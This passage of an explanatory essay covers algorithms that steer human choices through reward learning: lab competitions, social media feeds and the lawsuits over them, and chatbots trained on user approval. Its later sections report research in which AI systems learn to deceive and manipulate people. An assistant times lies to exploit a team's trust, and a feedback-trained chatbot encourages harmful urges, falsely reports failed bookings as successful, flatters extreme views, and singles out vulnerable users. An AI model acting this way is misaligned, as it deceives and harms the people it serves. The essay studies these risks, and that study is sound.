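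The two adversaries used the same human data and training method and opened in similar ways, differing only in their scores. An observer who watched only the first few rounds could easily have mistaken the profit-maximizer for a generous partner.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-button task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), the year before Dezfouli's paper. "Choice architecture" is the economist Richard Thaler's term for using psychological rules of thumb to nudge people without changing what the options are worth. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether quantitative models of learning could do better, an approach they called "choice engineering".

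They compare the problem to planning a weekly seminar where only some of the guest lecturers are interesting, and the organizer must decide when those lecturers should speak to keep attendance high all year. A choice architect who believes in first impressions might put the target button's rewards at the start and the other button's at the end. A choice engineer would use a model of the learner to search for the schedule that shifts its choices most toward the target. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, since each button's 25 rewards can fall on any of the 100 trials.

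In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the first-impressions schedule, a rule of thumb, got Q-learners to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learning reached 64%, and a neural network that adjusted the rewards to each player's choices reached 70%. A fixed schedule optimized for a different model of learning reached 53%, less than the first-impressions schedule.

The competition had a static track, in which entrants submitted a fixed list of rewards, and a dynamic track, in which they submitted a program that could react to each person's choices. The organizers recruited 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person faced one entry and earned 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for every reward found. As results came in, the organizers assigned more people to the entries that were doing best.

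The best fixed schedule used the CATIE model (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) credits its design to Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. The model combines people's tendencies to favour options that did well in similar circumstances, follow trends, repeat their last choice, and sometimes try something else.

The research behind CATIE shows why the simple learning rule isn't enough. According to *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), a rare win from a risky option has a "wavy" effect on later choices. People are relatively likely to choose the option again on the next trial and least likely on the one after that. The likelihood then rises for about 15 trials before falling again. The simple rule predicts only one rise after the win. The paper attributes the waves partly to people's efforts to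 find patterns in the outcomes.

### RaCaS and the pull of a pattern

A dynamic program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick) had the highest score in either track. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that people chose the program's target 69.8% of the time. A total of 262 people faced one of two nearly identical versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%.

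The idea came from watching colleagues try out early schedules. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, the colleagues kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic". The designers suspected that people liked both the money and the feeling of understanding the game, so they gave participants a pattern to discover on the target button.

| Trials | Target button pays on |
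|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second press |
| 12–25 | Every third press |
| 26–40 | Every fourth press |
| 41–60 | Every fifth press |
| 61–80 | Every fourth press |
| 81–100 | Every third press |

Each stage was in effect a short fixed-ratio schedule, like the café card. Soon after a participant worked out the rule, it changed slightly, and the participant could work out the new one. Pressing the other button stopped the pattern until the participant returned to the target. After ten unrewarded presses in a row, the program switched to an easier version.

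RaCaS also hid the other button's rewards by putting them on the same trials as the target's rewards, when a participant following the pattern had the strongest reason to stay with the target. Any remaining rewards had to go at the end, where a participant still willing to explore could find them.

Unpredictable rewards therefore can't be the only sign of exploitation. An inspector who looked only for variable-ratio schedules would miss RaCaS, although it steered people about as well as any algorithm yet tried on this task. Both RaCaS and Dezfouli's two-button adversary rewarded people often at first and less often once they had settled on the target, and both placed the other button's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to press it. The profit-maximizing trustee and Skinner's satirical lottery scheme for schoolchildren also started generously and then cut back.

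### What the steered players lost

People who favour one of two equally good buttons lose money only when they miss rewards because they have stopped looking for them. Among people who faced RaCaS, those who pressed the target button on 40% to 60% of trials found an average of 28 rewards. The rest found an average of 24.6, which earned them 3.4 cents less. The more strongly people favoured either button, the less they tended to earn.

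This comparison can't prove that the bias caused the loss. People who like to explore may press both buttons more evenly and also be better at spotting the late rewards. A comparison between algorithms is more convincing because the organizers decided which algorithm each participant faced. People who faced RaCaS earned about as much as they would have by pressing at random, which yields an average of 25 rewards. Under the other algorithms, even the more strongly biased participants averaged 28.6.

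The losses came from a feedback loop. The less often people pressed the other button, the more rewards RaCaS could put there without their finding them. When they did try it, they often found nothing, which gave them another reason to avoid it. In a related pattern that psychologists call the hot stove effect, a bad experience makes people avoid something, so they never learn that it has improved.

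The task also makes the third condition for exploitation unusually easy to assess, because participants had one stated goal. They were to collect as many rewards as possible, and few products have users with such a clear goal. If steering leaves participants with fewer rewards, they have made some choices more often than they would endorse if they knew how the rewards were arranged.

### Did a model win, or a principle?

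The organizers and RaCaS's designers draw opposite conclusions from the competition. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in their task. According to the Hebrew University announcement, the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed both Q-learning schedules and those based on intuition alone. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reply that a program built on a qualitative idea beat every other entry, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete.

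Part of the disagreement is about which track to count. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues note that the organizers' 2023 preprint described the static track, where CATIE won, whereas RaCaS competed in the dynamic track. But RaCaS's designers had also entered the static track, with schedules based on intuition. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the better of these reached about 64% and was not significantly behind the winner. Model-based schedules may still have beaten the typical intuitive schedule, but they didn't clearly beat the best one.

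The table compares these results with those of Dezfouli's adversary, which was not in the competition but used the same task. The figure for CATIE is an estimate based on the margins by which the two versions of RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule.

| Method | What it relied on | Adapts to each person | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS designers' fixed schedule | Intuition | No | About 64% |
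| CATIE schedule | Model of choice | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS | Psychological principle | Yes | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli's adversary | Network fitted to human data | Yes | 70% |

Adapting to the person seems to have mattered more than whether the method was based on a model or a principle. The fixed and adaptive methods differed by about five points, close to the six that Dan and Loewenstein found when they let their simulated schedule adapt. A fair test of the two approaches would compare RaCaS with an adaptive program built on CATIE.

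It is also unclear how much of RaCaS's success came from the regularity of its rewards. Participants found about three rewards on the target for every one on the other button, so an ordinary reward learner would also have come to prefer the target. To isolate the effect of regularity, researchers could run a second version that hides the other button's rewards just as well but gives the target's rewards at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't tell whether people were drawn by predictability, a sense of control or something else, such as a dislike of risk. They suggest comparing algorithms that differ in how regular the rewards are.

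The two sides may be closer than they seem, because both winning entries went beyond the simple learning rule by drawing on people's search for patterns. CATIE grew out of research on that search, and RaCaS gave people a pattern to find.

### The same method in groups

More recent experiments have extended the method from one person pressing buttons to groups. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used it to help people cooperate. Four players shared a pool of money. In each round, an algorithm divided some of the pool among them, and each player chose how much to put back and kept the rest. The money they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's maximum. If they kept too much, the pool ran out and the game ended.

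Koster and colleagues fitted neural networks to people's play, then trained an allocation algorithm on groups of these simulated players to maximize the total that the players took home. When they tested the algorithm on 40 new groups, those groups took home about 150% more than groups under the best of three hand-designed rules, which gave each player a share in proportion to what that person had last returned. The groups under the algorithm also shared the money more equally.

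The hand-designed rule tended to exclude people permanently, because a player who returned nothing received nothing and so had nothing to return. The trained algorithm also cut off players who gave too little, but only briefly, and it was more generous when the pool was full. After studying the algorithm's behavior, the researchers wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. This rule worked as well as the trained algorithm, and players liked it better.

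*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar approach used to do harm. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. For each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten questions, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. For the remaining 15, it could lie, and it used a model of the team's trust to decide when. To make a lie more believable, it sided with the student who had the best record so far when that student was wrong.

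Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. One was a formula from earlier psychological research, in which trust depends on how often someone has been right and wrong. The other was a neural network fitted to data from the game. The assistant that used the neural network significantly lowered scores among its 13 teams. The assistant that used the formula had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on its 12 teams. The two assistants also differed in how they planned and what score they maximized, so the choice of model may not explain the whole difference.

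The students lost trust in the assistant as its errors piled up, but by then its advice had already reduced their scores. In this game they learned the correct answer after every question, but people who rely on an assistant for advice about their health or career may not find out for months, or ever, whether it was right.

### From 100 presses to a real product

These experiments show that an algorithm can learn to steer people through rewards, but the 70% figure can't be applied to a commercial product. Participants in the two-button task were playing for cents, and it hardly mattered which button they pressed. Someone choosing between a chatbot and dinner with friends has much stronger reasons to resist being steered.

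The task was also short, and it measured which button people pressed rather than how long they kept going. Participants had little reason to quit, with only 100 presses to make and a small payment at the end. Nobody has shown that hiding rewards or stretching a pattern would bring people back the next day. In a longer task, participants might catch on, as Musaffar's students did with their assistant.

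Another difference is that the researchers told the adversary which button to favour, so they knew what to look for in its behaviour. A company that trains a system to increase the time users spend on its product may not know which habits the system has encouraged, and outsiders may not even know what the company measured.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that 69.8% is a lower bound on RaCaS's potential, because many of their design decisions were arbitrary and they could have tuned it further. That is plausible for the two-button task, but it doesn't follow that 69.8% is a lower bound in everyday life. They partly concede this, saying that the program may work less well outside the laboratory.

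In other respects, steering people would be easier for a real product than for the laboratory algorithms. It doesn't have to give equal rewards to the alternatives it competes with. It can also keep learning from the people it steers. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on a simulated player because training it on people would have been too slow, and they never updated it with the results from the 157 participants. An app with millions of users can test changes on them every day and keep the ones that raise its score.

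## Social media feeds trained on engagement

Social media feeds apply the laboratory method on a very large scale. A company picks a score, such as the time people spend in its app, and an algorithm learns from users' past reactions which posts raise it.

### How a feed chooses the next post

The simplest feed lists posts in reverse chronological order, with the newest first. An engagement-ranked feed instead predicts how a particular user would react to each available post, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. A simple score might be:

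score = chance of a click + 0.02 × expected seconds of viewing + 10 × added chance of a return visit

These weights are invented, but every company that ranks posts this way has to choose some. Suppose three posts are competing for the top of one woman's feed:

| Post | Chance of a click | Expected viewing | Added chance of a return visit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 5 seconds | 0.01 | 0.50 |
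| A political argument | 0.20 | 40 seconds | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Part one of a two-part story | 0.10 | 25 seconds | 0.06 | 1.20 |

The story comes first because she may return for part two. If the company counted only clicks, the friend's photo would come first. The formula doesn't measure whether she was glad to have seen a post.

A social media feed is more like Dezfouli's adversary than like a slot machine with fixed odds, which gives every player the same odds. The feed chooses each post for one person at one moment, and that person's reactions change its later predictions.

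Good posts turn up unpredictably because people don't post interesting things on a timetable. A feed can therefore resemble a variable-ratio schedule without anyone planning it. Ranking might make the rewards more or less predictable, depending on what the algorithm scores. An algorithm that scores each post separately puts the most promising ones first, so the feed gets worse as the user scrolls. An algorithm trained to lengthen the whole session could learn to save some good posts for later.

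An auditor with access to the company's predictions could compare the order of the posts with their predicted appeal. If the posts with the highest predicted appeal tended to appear just as users were about to leave, that would be a strong system-side sign of exploitation.

### Likes and the timing of posts

People also earn rewards by posting. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes affect how soon people post again. The study treated posting like the lever presses of a rat that can press whenever it chooses. Animals in such experiments press faster when rewards have been arriving faster.

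The explanation involves two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. Write τ for the wait between posts, C for the user's sensitivity to effort and R̄ for the average reward per day. In a simple version of the theory, the effort cost is C/τ and the cost of waiting is R̄ × τ. Their sum is smallest when

τ = √(C / R̄)

If C = 16, the best wait is four days when R̄ = 1 and two days when R̄ = 4. Users in the model adjust their waits without having to solve an equation. After each post, they change their wait according to a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward they got and a reference level set by the two costs. The same error updates their estimate of R̄.

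Lindström and colleagues fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where users have less reason to post for money. They compared the model with one in which each person has a typical wait between posts, unaffected by likes.

The learning model did better for about 70% of the Instagram users. When a user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low, the next post came about 18%, or roughly eight hours, sooner. On the forums it came 8% to 18% sooner. Each 1% rise in the reward rate on Instagram was associated with a wait about 0.34% shorter, less than the 0.5% that the square-root formula implies.

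The researchers sorted users into four groups by how they learned, and people in one group barely adjusted their posting in response to likes. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to value each additional like less.

To test cause and effect, the researchers had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes, as often as they wanted. The researchers controlled the likes, which supposedly came from other participants. Each post earned 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

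### What a good fit leaves open

The experiment is better evidence of reward learning than the million real posts. Someone on holiday may post more often and also get more likes because the photos are better, and a learning model could fit that pattern even if the likes had no influence on when they posted. Past likes did improve predictions of when people would post, compared with predictions based only on their earlier timing, but a holiday could produce that result too because it lasts several days.

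The main rival model was also easy to outperform because it treated each person's typical pace as fixed. Lindström and colleagues' own model also fitted better than several others they tried, including one based on how animals forage.

Even if a reward-learning model fit people's posting perfectly, that would not show exploitation. A gardener who posts more tulips because people admire them is learning from reward, and probably enjoys it. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't directly address whether heavy use is harmful or addictive. They studied posting rather than scrolling, and the likes on the real sites came from other users.

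The feed's algorithm can still influence those likes, because it decides how many people see each post. A system trained on return visits might learn to show a user's post to more people whenever that user was losing interest in the app. The system would then be using the extra likes as rewards, timed to bring the user back. Records of each post's audience would reveal the pattern.

### Paying people to use social media less

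*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used a randomized experiment to estimate how much of their social media use people would rather avoid. One treatment paid people to cut their use for a limited time. Another let them set limits on their future screen time.

Some of the reduction in social media use lasted after the payments ended. If people had been using social media only because each visit seemed worthwhile at the time, their use should have gone straight back up. Economists call this lasting effect habit formation, meaning that using something today makes a person use it more later. The term is broader than habit in the psychological sense, and reward learning is one possible cause.

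People who could set limits used social media substantially less. This suggests that they had trouble controlling their use, because a person who already spends as long on an app as she wants would gain nothing from a limit.

Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that both treatments brought people's screen time closer to the amount they considered ideal. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate. These self-reports may be a little too favourable, since people in a study about cutting down can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

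Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, that would be 37 minutes less. The 31% figure is an average, and it depends on assumptions about how habits form and how well people foresee them.

The experiment changed people's incentives and options but not their feeds, so it can't show how much of the 31% comes from ranking rather than from boredom or from having friends who make plans on Instagram. In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that policymakers consider measures to help people act on their own long-run preferences. Such measures could help whatever the cause.

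### Why a request for limits is a user-side sign

Asking for a limit is stronger evidence than complaining about screen time, because the person gives something up. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide how much use is too much. If a man sets a daily limit of 30 minutes on Sunday and overrides it on five evenings that week, the log shows that he repeatedly exceeded a limit he chose when he wasn't scrolling. This is close to a direct measure of whether he endorses his use on reflection.

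Measuring how many people want limits on an app will miss some who need them. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, and someone who doesn't expect to overuse an app has no reason to restrict it. Self-exclusion from gambling likewise misses people who don't expect to gamble too much.

Low demand can also mean that the tool is poor. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature encouraged teenagers to close the app. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that, at a trial in 2026, lawyers for a group of American states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting the feature in public even though very few teenagers used it. Most teenagers may have been happy with how much they used Instagram, but they may also have been unaware of the feature or seen no point in a reminder they could ignore. A company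 that wants to measure demand should offer a random sample of users a limit that is easy to find and hard to override.

### Clicks and stated preferences

Evaluators can also ask people about individual posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's engagement algorithm selected with those in a reverse chronological feed. The algorithm showed more tweets that were emotionally charged and hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

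An engagement score can easily produce this result. If a woman writes a furious reply to a tweet, the algorithm may count her reply as a success and show her more tweets like it. She might be replying out of wanting without liking, or out of a sense of duty to correct a falsehood, a motive she would endorse. The audit measured what people thought of the tweets, so it can't separate these explanations or show that reward learning brought anyone back to Twitter.

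The audit does provide evidence that the optimizer's choices differed from users' own, at least for political tweets. The comparison with a chronological feed matters because people might dislike political tweets however a company ranks them. The result applies to Twitter's algorithm at the time of the audit and may not apply to the one X (formerly Twitter) uses today.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may have increased the share of tweets that agreed with users' existing views. Stated preferences can be a poor guide in other ways too. For example, many people would probably ask for more documentaries than they would enjoy watching after work. A company could give some weight to both engagement and stated preferences, and investigate posts that people often click on but say they don't want.

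### Estimating how a feed changes preferences

Asking users what they want can also miss a problem if the feed has already changed their preferences. A man who started out watching cooking videos might now watch, and ask for, only celebrity feuds. Comparing his feed with his current preferences would reveal no problem.

Carroll and colleagues describe a way to estimate such changes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender system is an algorithm that chooses which items to show each user, as a feed does. The method works roughly like this:

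1. Fit a model to records of what users saw and chose, so that it predicts how their preferences change in response to recommendations.
2. Use the model to estimate the preferences that users would develop under a new recommender.
3. Estimate the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.
4. Judge the new recommender's choices by those preferences and by the ones users started with, as well as by the preferences it would produce.

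If the choices score well only by the preferences the recommender produced, the recommender may be succeeding by changing its users. Developers can penalize this during training. The table shows results for recommenders trained with an estimated model of user preferences, then tested on simulated users whose true preferences the researchers knew. Higher scores are better.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
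|---|---|---|
| Those that users developed under the recommender | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those that users started with | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those they would have developed under random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The ordinary recommender scored well on users' preferences after it had changed them, but poorly on the preferences they started with. The penalty fixed most of this problem, but lowered the score on users' new preferences by about 14%. A company that sells advertising might find even that drop hard to accept.

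Carroll and colleagues, like Dezfouli, trained an algorithm against a model of its users, but their aim was to prevent steering. Their results depend just as heavily on that model. A recommender that looks harmless when tested on a poor model of users might still change real people's preferences.

A change in preferences isn't always bad. A feed might introduce someone to opera, and she might be grateful for it. Random recommendations are also an odd standard for comparison, since nobody wants a random feed and the preferences it would produce are no more authentic than any others. The method can show that a feed is changing what people want, but deciding whether the change is exploitative still requires asking them, preferably after reminding them what they used to choose.

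### The American trials

Individuals, school districts and state attorneys general have filed more than 6,000 lawsuits against social media companies in four years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of making addictive products and aiming them at children.

The first personal injury case against social media companies to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., who said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal documents that her lawyers showed the jury, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other executives discussed how to attract and keep children and teenagers. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, replied that their services could not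 be blamed for complex mental health problems. In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

Internal documents are good evidence that a company chose features to increase use, but much weaker evidence that those features caused one woman's depression and anxiety, because nobody can observe how she would have been without the features. Jurors in a civil case still have to reach a verdict, based on which account they find more likely.

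After the verdict, the companies argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of lawful speech. They also relied on Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected both arguments in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

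The distinction between design and content may work in law, but it doesn't fit reward learning well, because the content of a feed is the reward. People would soon stop scrolling if the posts were blank. This gives the companies' argument some support but doesn't settle the matter, because the way a reward is delivered can be a problem even when the reward itself is harmless, as with money from a slot machine. To separate the effects of design and content, researchers could show the same posts to randomly chosen groups and vary a feature such as autoplay between them.

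Some people who doubt the verdicts have little sympathy for the companies. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but still warns readers to consider what they are cheering for. The $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico, which coverage of the trials sometimes groups with K.G.M.'s case, came from a case about protecting children from online predators, according to Claims Journal's *Snap, YouTube Settle School-Social Media Suit Ahead of Trial* (2026).

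A coalition of states took Meta to trial in federal court in August 2026. Former Meta employee Arturo Béjar testified that the company was obsessed with increasing its number of users. According to OPB, he also said Meta's internal studies had found that young people had harmful experiences much more often than the company publicly acknowledged.

The case ended in a settlement on 26 August, so the court never decided whether Instagram was addictive. Meta agreed to pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion and to restrict use by 13- to 17-year-olds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) sets out the main limits, some of which depend on Meta's competitors:

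| Limit | Under the settlement | If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined, for five years | One hour on each platform, for ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |

The apps will also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling, and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must hide like counts by default and stop sending teenagers push notifications during school hours. According to PPC Land (2026), it has six months to change its products, or until about the end of February 2027.

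Most of these terms restrict when and for how long teenagers can use the apps, and don't change the score the feed maximizes. The settlement does require options for adjusting the algorithm. An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff and publish summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

The auditor could compare users aged 17 years and 11 months, who will be subject to the limits, with users a month or two older, who won't be. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so the comparison would show how the whole package affects sleep, use and satisfaction, though not which part of it works. The auditor could also let people keep the two-hour limit when they turn 18. If many did, that would be good evidence that they had been using the apps more than they wanted before the limit existed.

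A second Los Angeles trial could have tested the evidence on addictive design again, but settlements ended it. Meta settled with a plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection, and Snap settled three days later, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The states' settlement doesn't end the separate claims by individuals and school districts, so other juries may still hear them.

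### The case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can therefore act if TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or did too little to reduce it. The Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok harmed a particular person, as K.G.M. had to prove against Meta and Google.

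In February 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, which "rewards" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped to take in 2025.

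The Commission's argument in February was partly about reward learning. Its word "autopilot" suggests a habit of scrolling that continues whether or not the next video is good. TikTok could test this by showing a random group of users slightly worse videos for a week. If they scrolled just as much but enjoyed it less, the Commission's description would look accurate.

In November the Commission added preliminary findings about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's "For You" feed repeatedly shows young or vulnerable users content that could damage their mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) notes that these findings closely match research by Amnesty International. Amnesty found that the feed could lead children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

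Rabbit holes can be harmful without exploiting reward learning. A feed may show a sad teenager more sad videos simply because it correctly predicts that she will watch them. Limiting her time on the app would reduce how many she sees but not their share of her feed. Dittmer calls for binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. The Commission has not yet made a final decision on either set of findings.

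### Objections to the word "addiction"

"Addiction" can mean several things in these disputes. Allcott and colleagues use it to mean habit formation and self-control problems, not a clinical disorder, so the 31% estimate could be correct even if none of the users had a disorder. Critics can accept the evidence of overuse and still object to a word that suggests illness.

The companies can also object that the label assumes the feed causes harm. Depression may make teenagers scroll more, so a link between heavy use and poor mental health doesn't show that the feed did the damage. This is the strongest part of the companies' defence, and internal documents about keeping teenagers on Instagram don't show that the feed harmed them.

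The label "addiction" may also make people seem more helpless than they are. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, ordinary users cut back substantially once they had a way to set limits. But many people call themselves addicted because they have tried to cut down and failed, and it would be odd to dismiss their experience just because they use a clinical term loosely.

Blaming addicted individuals suited the gambling industry because it drew attention away from the machines. Social media companies reject the addiction label because plaintiffs use it to describe their products.

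## Language models trained on user approval

A social media feed chooses among posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can change what it tells people. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next words in huge amounts of text. Developers then train the models further on ratings of their answers, some of which come from ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

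One danger of this training is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for this reason within days of releasing it.

### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the answer is scored on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

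The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and training compares two replies. The numbers are invented:

| Reply | Quality score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the flattering reply over the candid one once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight. The developers could exceed that threshold without deciding that the model should flatter anyone.

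Companies have good reasons to train models on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this feedback is free to collect, suits a company that wants satisfied customers, and could help a model adapt to each person. OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

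Approval can rise without the user being better off. People often like answers that support their existing views. They also rate an answer before they have experienced the consequences of following it, and they may not be able to see what the chatbot did. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

Paid raters have some of the same weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It may have a lot about a user, from the conversation or from stored memories of earlier ones. A model can therefore learn to behave differently with different people.

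### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training a model on user feedback alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They simulated users with other language models, which they instructed to take a person's point of view and rate each reply from 1 to 10.

The conversations took place in four settings, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings for them. In each setting, the chatbot could earn good ratings by behaving badly.

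| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage the urge |
| Help with bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Lie that it had succeeded, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the risk and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
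| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Each round of training had three steps:

1. The current model held a batch of conversations, and the simulated users rated them.
2. The researchers kept the top sixteenth as positive examples, standing in for a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth as negative ones.
3. They trained the model to make replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely.

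For the third step, the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from examples individually labeled good or bad. Many other methods need two answers to the same prompt, which a thumbs-up button doesn't provide. They repeated the rounds until ratings stopped rising, then tested the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. Before training, the model had behaved well in almost all conversations except some about risky actions.

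These replies first appeared by chance, because the model's answers vary a little each time. Slightly more encouraging answers got better ratings, so the next version of the model was more encouraging on average. The researchers saw the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

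### Learning to target 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is realistic for booking, since users can't see a failed booking that the chatbot hides. It is much less realistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into vulnerable users, who rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background description, which portrayed the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

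Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could get the highest ratings from both groups only by treating them differently.

Training on only the best-rated conversations can give a small group of users disproportionate influence. Suppose a developer collects 1,600 conversations, about 32 of them with vulnerable users, and keeps the top 100 as positive examples. If the vulnerable users give top ratings whenever the chatbot encourages them, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

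The model didn't need a description of the user as gullible. In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable and the researchers changed the clues:

- When the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.
- When there was no background description and the opening messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but managed it with two.
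- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

Those 20% are mistakes, which should lower the average rating more as vulnerable users become rarer. Suppose encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If half of users are vulnerable, a weak clue is enough, but if only 2% are, there are 49 other users for each vulnerable one, so a clue has to be at least 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. The follow-up experiments therefore don't show that a model could pick out a rare group from subtle hints. An explicit description in the chatbot's memory makes vulnerable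 users much easier to identify.

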